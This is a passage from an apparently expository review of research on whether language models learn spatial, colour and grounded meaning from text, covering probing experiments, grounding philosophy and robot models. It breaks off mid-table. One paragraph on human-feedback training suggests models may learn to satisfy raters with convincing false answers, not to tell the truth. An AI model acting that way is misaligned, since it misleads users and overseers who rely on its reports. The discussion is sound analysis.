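A very small model can learn to answer questions about cardinal directions. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) raised the score of Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 4% to 100% by training it further on such questions. When they trained it only on the simplest lake questions, it gave the opposite of the right answer to every island question, as it would if it had learned only the rule for lakes.

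Andreakis and colleagues conclude that the model matches sentence patterns and has no map of space. They point to an experiment that removed every prompt containing "north-east" or "south-west" from the training data. Accuracy on questions with those directions was 33%, but leaving out particular verbs or subjects did not reduce accuracy. The perfect score also didn't carry over to a benchmark that requires chaining several spatial relations. Models trained on the compass questions scored 13–15% on it, about the same as before training.

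Another of their results suggests that the model learned more than fixed question-answer pairs. They removed from training every question whose answer was one particular direction, but left that direction in other prompts. The model still got 94% of the removed questions right. It had probably learned from ordinary text which directions are opposites, and the extra training taught it when to use that knowledge.

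### Directions that turn with the body

In *Grid Spatial Understanding*, Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) used text coordinates to compare fixed directions with directions that turn with the body. Suppose a traveller starts at (0, 0), facing up the y axis, and is told "right 2, forward 1". In a fixed frame, "right" always means along the x axis and "forward" up the y axis, so the traveller ends at (2, 1). In a body-centred frame, the traveller turns right, walks to (2, 0) and continues in the same direction to (3, 0).

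In one task, the models received a path as a list of coordinates and had to write the instructions. In another, they received no coordinates and had to convert compass directions into body-centred ones. Each score below is the share of answers in which every step was right.

| Model | Fixed frame | Body-centred frame | Compass to body-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
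| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

The models' written reasoning helps explain the errors. The models often worked out the traveller's new heading correctly and then moved as if the traveller hadn't turned. Sidhu and Hockenmaier suspect that training biases the models towards the standard orientation of coordinate axes, and that updating the frame is also difficult in itself.

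Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved these tasks completely and also handled fractional steps and turns that didn't line up with the axes. It did less well when it had to follow body-centred instructions, pick out two structures from a long list of blocks and describe where one was relative to the other, scoring 0.62, where 1 means that all the spatial terms were right. So by early 2026, the best models could keep track of a turning body in simple cases. But Google also trained Gemini on images, so these results don't show how much a model can learn about directions from text alone.

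### Opposite directions inside Llama

A model can get directions right by calculating with coordinates or following rules about words, without arranging directions geometrically inside its vectors. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for such an arrangement in Llama 3.2 3B. They gave it sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind), and recorded the vector at the last word.

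A linear probe recovered the spatial relation almost perfectly. This isn't surprising, because the relation word comes earlier in the same sentence. A better test would compare "The cup is above the table" with "The table is below the cup", which describe the same scene with opposite relation words.

The angles between the relations are more informative than the probe's accuracy. If the model has three spatial axes, the direction for "below" should be opposite to the direction for "above", and both should be at right angles to "left". In the original vectors at layer 24, "left" and "right" were within about 15° of being opposite. "Above" and "below" were 63° from opposite, and "in front" and "behind" were 84° from opposite, or nearly at right angles to each other.

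Tehenan and colleagues then reduced the vectors to three dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the dimensions along which the data vary most. Afterwards, the vectors in each of the three pairs were within about 12° of pointing in opposite directions. The vectors for combined relations were also much closer to the sums of their parts. The angle between the sum of "above" and "right" and the average vector for "above and right" fell from 67° to 7°.

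Some of this improvement may come from the method. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average vector, which can make unrelated vectors look like opposites. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but subtracting their average, (0.5, 0.5), leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are exact opposites. The effect is weaker with six vectors than with two, and a control with six unrelated words would show how much it contributes. Until someone runs that control, there is good evidence only for left and right being opposites in the model's own space.

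The researchers also tested whether these directions affect the model's answers. They changed the last vector before the answer to

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original vector, v the direction for a relation and α the strength of the change. They then asked where the object was, and counted a success if the answer contained the target word. This worked in all 100 attempts each for above, below and left, in 79 for right, in 62 for in front, and in only 5 for behind.

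Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it is spread over several words, but that can't explain why "behind", a single word, did worst. The reduced space may be part of the problem, because it makes in front and behind look like opposites when the original vectors are nearly at right angles. But above and below were also far from opposite in the original space, and steering them worked every time.

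A simpler explanation for even the successful cases is that adding the direction for "above" makes the model more likely to write that word. The experiment would be more convincing if the answer had to be a different word. For example, researchers could steer the model towards placing the cup above the table and ask which object is lower. If the model used the direction as a position in space, it should answer "the table".

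### The same grid in six formats

Describing the same layout in several ways can separate the layout from the words that describe it. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, had Llama models move an agent to a goal on a five-by-five grid by choosing up, down, left or right. The study described the grid in six text formats, including coordinates, a picture made of symbols, and prose. Llama 3.1 8B reached the goal in 66% of trials with its best coordinate format but in at most 30% with any format that didn't use coordinates.

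Linear probes recovered information about the grid from the model's vectors in every format. However, a probe trained on one format did very badly on the others, although the drop was smaller between similar formats. Most of this information therefore seems tied to how the text presents the grid.

Martorell also looked for individual units (single numbers within a layer) that behaved consistently across formats. No unit responded to a particular square of the grid in all six formats. But 286 units correlated in every format with whether the model's move was correct, compared with 12 in a shuffled control. These units were also slightly more active, on average, on unrelated questions about space than on other questions.

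The results suggest some abstraction, though it is unclear what the units represent. A unit that predicts correct moves might track the model's confidence instead of the positions of the agent and the goal. A unit that responds to questions about space might be responding to their vocabulary, which differs from that of other questions.

Silencing the 286 units lowered the success rate from 59% to 55%. Two runs of the intact model with the same format differed by more than this, scoring 66% and 59%, so the model doesn't seem to need these units for this task. Martorell also tried silencing every unit correlated with correct moves in the best format, but these made up about 60% of the total, and the model stopped producing sensible output, so neither intervention shows how the model navigates.

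### Probing for the locations of real places

Place names offer a much larger test, because each place has a known latitude and longitude. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. They compared each probe's error with the error after shuffling the coordinates among the cities:

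error reduction = 1 − (error with real coordinates / error with shuffled coordinates)

With a linear probe, the reduction was 0.56 for the large version of BERT, 0.50 for Word2Vec and 0.36 for GPT-2. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, so the probes could often find the right continent but not much more. The newer models also showed little sign of encoding more geography than Word2Vec.

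In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) got much better results from Meta's Llama 2. They found linear representations of location for places around the world, in the United States and in New York City. They also found individual neurons that encode spatial coordinates. They took this as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics and have the basic ingredients of a world model.

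*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reran the worldwide test with simpler vectors. GloVe vectors reflect which words appear together, and a place name's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Wikipedia2Vec can give each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, so it can distinguish places that share a name. The table compares them on the same 5,984 places, none of which were used to train the probes. R² is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains.

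| Vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 |

An R² of 0.79 therefore doesn't require a network that processes text in context, and it may not require detailed geographic information either. Places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions, so their names appear near similar words. Barenholtz calculated that guessing the average location of each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96, higher than Llama's score. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe.

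This is a good reason not to treat a high R² as evidence of a detailed map, but Llama may represent local geography better than 0.35 suggests. Barenholtz also removed from Llama's vectors everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. Within countries, the new probe's predictions correlated with latitude at 0.55 and with longitude at 0.53. The original probe probably missed some of this detail because almost all the variation it had to explain was between countries.

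A stricter test leaves a whole continent out of the training data. If latitude corresponded to one direction in Llama's vectors, a probe trained on the other continents should still put the missing continent's northern places north of its southern ones. But for every type of vector, the predictions for the missing continent were worse than guessing its average location. The probes may have relied on regional clues because these were the easiest way to fit the training places, so a general direction for latitude could still exist, although these experiments haven't found one.

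Longitude also complicates probing because it wraps around the Earth. Longitudes 179° east and 179° west are 2° apart, but an ordinary linear probe treats them as 358° apart. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) examines whether the vectors of place names reflect this loop, though its method gives only imprecise coordinates.

A probe can predict latitude accurately even if the model doesn't connect latitude with the word "north". Researchers could test for this connection by gradually shifting a city's vector along the probe's direction and asking the model whether the city is north of Rome. If the model uses that direction to answer, its answer should change when the probe's prediction passes Rome's latitude, but not when the vector is shifted similarly along the direction for longitude.

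## What matching structure shows about having a concept

Suppose a model's vectors did arrange cities by latitude and colours by hue. It would still be an open question whether the model had the concepts "north" and "red". Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that it would have much of them, and they cite the results of Abdou and colleagues and of Patel and Pavlick as support. The argument has four steps:

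1. A concept's relations to other concepts largely determine what it is.
2. People's writing reflects those relations.
3. Models trained on that writing learn them.
4. Such a model therefore has much of the concept already, and a few examples can connect it to the world.

### Meaning from relations

Piantadosi and Hill point out that a postage stamp doesn't have to be a small piece of printed paper. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. These would still be stamps, because their users would pay for them and attach them to letters for delivery. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" depends on its links to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". The theory also explains how people can think about justice, which nobody can point to, and use the equation f = ma without knowing what mass ultimately is.

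The argument is less convincing for colours. Someone who knows that red is closer to orange than to green, but can't tell a red apple from a green one, lacks part of what most people would call knowing what red is. Piantadosi and Hill allow for this by treating reference, the link between a word and the things it picks out, as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts and not for others. For a word like "and", the relations may be the whole meaning, as Coelho Mollo and Millière accept in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). The argument also handles grammatical concepts fairly easily, because a subject and its verb are both in the text. It needs the most support for words like "red" and "north".

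### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone, however much text it is trained on. The paper defines meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across and usually concern something outside language. Training text contains the expressions but not the intents, so a model trained only on text has no examples of the relation it would have to learn.

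In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. It can manage small talk, but the other person then describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, and later asks how to fight off a bear with sticks. The octopus doesn't know what any of these words refer to, and Bender and Koller expect it to fail.

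Contrary to this prediction, language models now answer such questions well. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. But the main objection still applies, because if someone put a coconut and a mango in front of the octopus, it wouldn't know which one to call a coconut.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. That seems fair, because if meaning is by definition a relation to something outside the text, relations within the text can't be all of it. But even under that definition, a learner might infer a relation it has never observed. Bender and Koller discuss a case like this, in which Java code on GitHub includes tests that pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs. They accept that a model equipped to recognise these tests could learn something about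 what programs do, and they count the tests as partial grounding. Colour is harder, because a programmer can write down a program's output in full, whereas an RGB code is only another piece of text.

Another reply is that speakers don't need their own contact with what they talk about. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) begins with the objection that a model's sentences might mean no more than figures that ants happen to trace in the sand. Mandelkern and Linzen answer, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference. If so, a model could refer to red even if its colour vectors were in random order, and matching structure would be irrelevant to reference. On the broader question of understanding,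 about half of the language researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### What text preserves

To explain how text could reflect the structure of the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that "red" may occur near "orange" more often than near "green". They also note that "left" and "right" often occur together. But red and orange are neighbours in colour space, while left and right are opposites. A learner therefore can't work out how close two words are in meaning just from how often they occur together. It also has to compare the other words each one occurs with.

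Piantadosi and Hill draw an analogy with a result from physics, where researchers can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a single measurement repeated over time. Text might similarly preserve the structure of the thinking that produced it. The analogy is only suggestive, because the mathematics assumes one system that follows fixed laws, and millions of authors are not such a system. But the physics result does show that data can contain more information than it appears to.

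From text, models learn only a rough version of the relations between colours or directions. BERT matches CIELAB on about 62% of comparisons between pairs of colours. In Llama's original vectors, Tehenan and colleagues found that only left and right were close to opposite.

### The symmetry of the compass

A model that represented only the relations between directions, even perfectly, wouldn't have enough information to match each name to its direction. There are 24 ways to assign the names north, south, east and west to four directions on the ground, and eight of them keep all the opposites and right angles. Four of these are rotations (by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°) and four are reflections.

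Examples reduce the number quickly:

| Directions someone has pointed out | Arrangements left |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| North | 2 |
| North and south | 2 |
| North and east | 1 |

Once north is known, south must be opposite, so pointing out south adds nothing. East and west could still be the wrong way round. A model can solve Patel and Pavlick's rotated worlds because a prompt that shows north and east determines the rotation. However, the prompt connects the words to positions in a grid of characters, not to directions on the ground.

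More text can break the symmetry between the four directions without solving the problem. Only the east has sunrises, so the sentence "the sun rises in the east" distinguishes east from the other three directions, but this helps only a learner that can already recognise a sunrise.

Colour space is less regular. These are the CIELAB distances between four pure colours on a standard screen:

| | Green | Blue | Yellow |
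|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 171 | 176 | 114 |
| Green | | 259 | 66 |
| Blue | | | 235 |

All six distances differ, so only one of the 24 ways of assigning the names preserves them. The relations alone can therefore determine which colour is which, if the match is close enough. With only red, green and blue, swapping green and blue would change two distances by about 5, a difference that could easily be lost in a match as loose as BERT's. Adding yellow makes the swap obvious because yellow is much closer to green than to blue.

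Abdou and colleagues found that shuffling the colours among their 18 terms removed the match. The correct assignment therefore matches better than random ones, but some other assignment might match as well or better. Searching for the best-matching assignment without using the correct one would show how far BERT's colour relations determine which colour each term names.

Irregularity doesn't solve a more basic problem, which is that nothing in the compass's pattern makes it a pattern of directions. The four seasons have the same pattern, with summer opposite winter and spring opposite autumn. Coelho Mollo and Millière trace this objection to philosophers including Newman, writing in 1928, and Goodman. If a structure-preserving map were enough for reference, almost anything could represent almost anything else, because such maps are so easy to find.

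### How many examples it takes

Two examples are enough for the compass because it lies in a plane. Determining a rotation or reflection in d dimensions takes d linearly independent examples, and more if the match is imprecise. A few examples may therefore be enough for a small domain like colour, but probably not for a whole vocabulary. Even for colour, Patel and Pavlick's prompts contained 63 examples, and GPT-3 named only 23% of the held-out colours correctly.

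In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) made the connection on a larger scale. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. They did this for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only on text, and for Qwen3-VL 2B, which also takes images. They used 1,446 words to fit a single rotation from Llama's directions to Qwen's 1,024-dimensional image vectors.

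The rotation also worked for words that weren't used to fit it. When Murphy and Brostow took Llama's direction from "dog" to "elephant", rotated it and added it to Qwen's vectors for a photograph of a dog, Qwen answered that the photograph showed an elephant. The change affected only the part of the image where they added it. This is much stronger evidence than an alignment score, because a relation learned from text changed another model's output in the predicted way. But the test covered only 12 kinds of object, and Qwen's training on images paired with text may have produced some of the match.

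They therefore repeated the experiment with image classifiers that had never received text. They fitted a rotation on nearly 600 class names and used it to map Llama's directions for other classes into the classifiers. The mapped directions raised the score of the right class above almost all the others. However, people had sorted the training images into named categories, so human language had already shaped what the classifiers learned. The experiments also leave Llama unchanged, and show that the relations among its directions are good enough for someone else to connect them to images.

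### The vector grounding problem

A person who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. The psychologist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to explain what he called the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face the same problem with vectors in place of symbols. Part of the confusion, they say, comes from using "grounding" for five different things:

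| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word's representation to |
|---|---|
| Referential | The thing itself |
| Sensorimotor | Representations of sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | Other words |
| Communicative | What the other speaker means by the word |
| Epistemic | Facts in a store of knowledge |

Referential grounding is the only kind of grounding that connects representations to the world. The other kinds connect representations to one another and leave open how any of them comes to be about anything. A match between colour words and CIELAB is evidence of relational grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it can contribute to reference, but only if two further conditions are also met.

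The first requirement is a causal link. The model's states must carry information about the thing, and the model must use that information. People's writing can supply this link indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others. A model learns the word from what people write, which adds one more step to the chain.

The second is a history of learning that gives those states a function they can fail to perform. Learning to predict the next word isn't enough, because success depends only on the text. But developers also train chatbots on human feedback, where people rank answers partly by whether they are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the model the function of producing true statements, so that a false answer counts as misrepresenting the world. They suggest more tentatively that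 examples in a prompt can also give a model this function, and mention Patel and Pavlick's colour task.

It is doubtful that human feedback gives a model the function of representing the truth. Raters reward answers they believe, so a false answer that convinces them gets the same reward as a true one. The training might therefore give the model the function of satisfying raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a representation can be wrong most of the time, as when harmless noises constantly alarm a prey animal. This shows that errors are compatible with representing the truth, but not that the training selects for truth rather than approval. The colour task has a similar weakness, because the right answer in the rotated version depends on the prompt and not on what any colour looks like.

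### Unit tests for concepts

Even if a model as a whole can refer to things, that doesn't tell us which of its vectors, if any, is its concept of red. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts into four tests for a network:

- Grounded: its labels depend on the features that define the concept.
- Token of type: one detector recognises the concept wherever it occurs.
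- Modular: removing one concept leaves the others intact.
- Causal: removing a concept prevents the network from making decisions that depend on it.

The tests used five image networks and drawings with made-up names such as "dax". Each of the 18 names stood for a combination of layout, shape and type of edge. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal row of clean-edged ovals.

The networks labelled about 98% of ordinary drawings correctly. For the second test, the researchers trained linear probes to detect a feature such as "vertical" in drawings with one combination of shape and edge, then tested the probes on other combinations. Accuracy was around 75%, and higher when the training drawings were more varied. The networks also largely passed the modularity test.

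All five networks failed the causal test. With layout removed, they should have confused drawings that differ only in layout, but they still told them apart far more often than chance. The classifier that chose the names evidently relied on something other than what the probe had found. The networks may have stored "horizontal ovals" as a unit, separately from "horizontal" and "oval".

The removal method could also be at fault, as Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge. They used only the first round of the erasure procedure from *Amnesic Probing*, so other directions may still have contained the layout. Further rounds didn't settle the matter because they made the networks worse at everything.

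### When a probe result shows a representation

Harding offers a stricter account of what such an experiment has to do. A set of vectors represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the vectors carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information for its task.
- Misrepresentation: the vectors can be wrong about the property.

A successful probe is enough to meet the first criterion, but Pimentel and colleagues' proof implies that almost any network would meet it.

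To show that a model uses a property, a researcher has to alter the vectors so that every plausible probe for that property becomes less certain, while the answers from probes for other properties barely change. The output must then get worse in the expected way. In "The man with the children [gap] at us", a model should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". After the researcher erases grammatical number, the two should be about equally likely. If the model switched to the past tense instead, the experiment would have damaged something else. By this standard, Lovering and Pavlick's result shows little about their networks until someone shows that other probes can no longer find the layout.

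Testing for misrepresentation requires the opposite experiment, on cases the model gets wrong. Harding imagines that BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing only the part of speech encoded in the word's vector to "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

Yetman leaves this criterion out on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. It still seems worth keeping as a test, since researchers can use it to predict which errors they should be able to repair. Harding's criteria don't solve the grounding problem and aren't meant to. They take the model's task as given and apply most naturally to properties of the text.

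### A syntactic result and a colour result

The experiment by Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald on fillers and gaps provides one of the best candidates for a syntactic representation. The table compares their result with Abdou and colleagues' result for colour terms.

| Criterion | Fillers and gaps in Pythia | Colour terms in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Carries information | Yes | Yes, but random vectors could too |
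| Same across cases | Partly: directions transferred to new constructions, less well between "who" and "what" | Not tested on colour words left out of training |
| Separate from other properties | Partly: much less effect on control sentences | Not tested |
| Used by the model | Yes: swapping changed the predicted continuation | Not tested |
| Can be wrong | Not tested | Not tested |

The syntactic result is strong because the researchers intervened and predicted the effect. It would be stronger if they had also used probes to check that the swap left other properties unchanged.

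Lu and colleagues came closer to testing misrepresentation when they tried to correct a small model's wrong answers about who was to leave. Pushing the vectors along a probe's direction corrected none of them, so this gives no evidence that the model failed because its vectors were wrong in that direction. Replacing whole vectors worked better, but it also changed many other properties, which Harding's criteria don't allow.

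The first of Lovering and Pavlick's tests doesn't apply to colour terms in its original form, because BERT receives no images whose colours a researcher could change. The causal tests do apply, and a researcher could run one by moving the vector for "violet" towards "yellow" in small steps and asking the model at each step which other colours violet resembles. Harding's criteria don't involve distance, so by those criteria a model could represent colours with its vectors in any order, as long as later layers could tell them apart. But if the model uses the arrangement of the vectors, its answers as the vector moves should change in the order that CIELAB predicts, while it continues to treat "violet" as an adjective and a colour.

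## From text to simulated and physical environments

If a language model learns from text how positions or meanings relate, the same structure might help a model that sees a room or moves a robot arm. Researchers sometimes say that structure "carries over" from text to such models, which can mean four things:

1. Models that see or act develop the same structure as text-only models.
2. A simple map, such as a rotation, links the vectors of a text-only model with those of a model that sees or acts.
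3. A model that has already learned from text needs less experience to learn to act.
4. The structure guides what a robot or simulated agent does.

One of these can be true without the others. For example, a model that controls a robot might have vectors that closely match a language model's but have no effect on the robot's arm.

### A text model that writes programs for a robot

A small grid is a good place to start because text can describe it completely. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses Karel, a teaching language in which programs steer a robot around a grid. The grids were eight by eight, and the programs were plain sequences of five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker.

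Each training text contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, and then the program itself. The texts never showed the grid partway through a program. A model with 350 million parameters learned to predict the next token in 500,000 of these texts. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

Jin and Rinard recorded the model's vectors as it wrote, and ran each unfinished program to find where the robot would be. They trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle, then used the geometric mean of the three accuracies as a single score.

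A powerful probe could learn to run the program itself if the vectors merely listed the starting grid and the operations so far, just as it could learn to parse a sentence itself. To test for this, Jin and Rinard changed what the operations meant, ran the same programs again and trained new probes to predict the new states from the same vectors. If the vectors held only that list, the new probes should do as well as the original ones.

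| Probe | Real meanings (%) | Left and right turns swapped (%) | All five meanings changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The vectors fit the real meanings best with every probe. Swapping left and right is the fairer test, because a mirror-image path is as easy to work out from a list as the original. When all five meanings change, four of the operations turn the robot instead of two, so its direction is harder to track whatever the vectors contain. When only left and right are swapped, the gap is 5.9 points for the linear probe and 1.7 for the largest probe, which suggests that a strong probe can do much of the interpretation itself.

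The model could also have kept a copy of the final grids from the prompt, which show where the robot ends up under the real meanings. That would favour the original probes even if the model never tracked the robot along the way. Comparing them with probes given only the grids and the list of operations would help rule this out.

Recall of training examples is a less likely explanation. Every training program had at least six operations, so the texts never included the result of a shorter one. Yet after a single operation, the probe with one hidden layer identified the robot's direction 76.7% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among four directions.

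Jin and Rinard also report that the vectors predict states the program hasn't reached yet, but the evidence is weak. Two operations ahead, the largest probe scored 77.3%, against 75.6% for assuming that the robot's current state wouldn't change. One operation ahead, it scored 79.2%, below the 83.9% from the same assumption.

The study shows that spatial structure can develop in a model trained only on text, including a kind of text that Bender and Koller thought would help only a learner built to recognise program tests. It doesn't compare this structure with that of a model that processes images or takes actions. It also doesn't show that the model uses the structure to write programs, because Jin and Rinard changed only what the probes had to predict, not the model's vectors. They contrast this with an earlier study of Othello, in which researchers edited a model's internal representation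 of the board and its next moves fitted the edited board. The same test for Karel would change the robot's direction in the model's vectors and check whether the next operation changes to match.

### Instructions learned through action

Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, tested whether learning to act produces the same structure as learning from text. They trained an agent in BabyAI, a simulated room of six by six squares. The agent received an instruction such as "pick up the blue key" and an image of the part of the room in front of it. It learned by imitating 10,000 demonstrations from a program that could carry out every instruction. Its word vectors began with no information about meaning, so they could reflect only what helped it choose actions. After training, it succeeded in about 95% of tasks that involved moving away from an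 object and 85% of the others.

The researchers then compared the agent's vectors for all 108 instructions with vectors from four language models and two vision-language models, CLIP and BLIP. For each instruction, they listed the k most similar instructions according to the agent's vectors and the k most similar according to the other model's, then calculated the share that appeared in both lists. This comparison used no trained map. The table shows selected results, averaged over ten training runs. The last column adds a baseline that the study does not include.

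| k | Random vectors | CLIP | BERT | BLIP | Llama | Grouping by opening phrase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Milano and Nolfi describe the agreement with Llama and BLIP as surprisingly high, since language models that predict the next word agree with one another at only 0.83 to 0.93 for k = 15. But the instructions combine six opening phrases, such as "go to" and "avoid", with 18 objects, so each instruction shares its phrase with 17 others. If two models both placed those 17 closest but in unrelated orders, their lists of the k closest instructions would overlap by k/17 on average, the value in the last column. The real scores are no higher, except BLIP's at k = 1, where the difference is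 well within the variation between training runs.

So the agreement may mean only that the models group instructions that share words. A better test would use the synonyms in the data. "Go to the red ball" and "move towards the red ball" require the same actions, so an agent that groups instructions by action should place them closer together than "go to the red ball" and "go to the red key". Researchers could check whether the language models do the same.

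The study mainly tests whether the same structure appears in a model that acts. It also tests for a simple map by finding the rotation that best fits the agent's vectors to each model's. The remaining mismatch was about 0.75 to 0.80 for the best language models, compared with about 1 for unrelated vectors, so a rotation captures only a little of the structure. The agent computes these vectors from the instruction alone, before combining them with the image, so they don't show how it represents the room.

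An earlier study, *Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations* (Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy, 2023), looked for a simple map from words to physical behaviour. It used data from a simulated agent that tried to stack nine kinds of object on a cube. A sphere rolls off, for example, and a cylinder stays only if it lands on its flat side. A small network turned 43 measurements of each attempt into a vector, so that attempts with similar behaviour had nearby vectors. The network was trained without cones or cylinders but still separated those placed on a flat side from those placed on a round one.

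The researchers then used five examples of each word to fit a linear map with a constant shift from the word vectors of BERT and three similar models to this space of objects. This resembles Piantadosi and Hill's proposal that a few examples can connect a text model to the world. For XLM, one of these models, a map fitted only on object names put most instances of "flat" among the flat-sided objects and "round" among the round ones. Learning object names first usually helped to separate words for properties and actions, but learning those words first helped less with object names.

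Context could explain part of this. The word vectors came from sentences such as "The cubes were flat on all sides", and a contextual vector for "flat" also contains information about the cubes. The map might therefore put "flat" near cubes because the sentence mentions them. Taking "flat" from sentences about roads or pancakes would remove that information.

Neither experiment tests whether learning from text reduces the training an agent needs to learn to act. Milano and Nolfi suggest that language models could give agents such a head start. To test this, researchers would have to train the same agent with and without a language model's vectors and count the demonstrations each version needs to reach the same success rate. The robot models below build on pretrained language or vision-language models, but the studies of their vectors don't include this comparison either.

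### Probing a robot model

A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. OpenVLA, one of the best-known open models of this kind, combines Llama 2 7B with a vision system and was trained on nearly a million robot demonstrations. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the vectors from OpenVLA's input and from each of its 32 layers to identify relations between objects (such as left-of, behind and on), whether the robot had grasped something, and what it should move towards.

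The data came from ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to pick up one of two black bowls and put it on a plate. The researchers recorded five successful attempts at each task and assigned each attempt entirely to either training or testing, so that a probe wasn't tested on moments neighbouring those it was trained on. Accuracy was above 90% in most layers and clearly lower at the input. The researchers had expected relations between objects to be easiest to recover in early layers and information about actions in later ones, but found no such pattern.

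The researchers removed labels that were true less than 1% or more than 99% of the time, but always answering "false" would still score 98% on a label that is true 2% of the time. They didn't report that baseline, or use a control task or an untrained model.

The scenes were also nearly identical. Apart from the two bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten tasks, so a probe could learn to identify the task and infer the objects' positions from that. Lu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this made probing much easier and may have hidden differences between layers. The study shows that relations can be decoded from a robot model under these conditions, but not that they have the same arrangement as in a text model, that they could be decoded in a new room or that the robot uses them.

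A model can also behave poorly even when probes decode the relevant information accurately. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports probes that recovered the information linking instructions to the scene with over 99% accuracy, and concludes that the model's problem lay later, in how it produces actions.

### What guides a robot's reach

Altering a robot model's vectors shows more directly whether they affect its behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of OpenVLA in simulation and π0 on a physical arm by altering the models' activations as they ran, without retraining them. This shows that researchers can control a robot through its model's internal vectors, but it doesn't show what those vectors normally represent.

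A more precise experiment appears in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026). It covers three models: π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. Each has a vision-language model, which processes the images and the instruction, and an "action expert", which uses the resulting vectors to compute the arm's movement. The researchers copied vectors from one run into another and measured how far the planned path shifted:

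E = ⟨p′ − p, q − p⟩ / ‖q − p‖²

where p is the original path, p′ the path after the copying and q the path to the other object in the same scene. If the copying has no effect, E is 0. If it sends the arm all the way to the other object, E is 1.

Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. A copied vector might carry the layout of the scene, the name of the requested object or the location to reach for. The researchers distinguished these by copying from three kinds of run:

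| What the copied vectors carry | Banana requested, objects swapped | Banana requested, same scene | Apple requested, objects swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the scene | Arm changes side | No change | Arm changes side |
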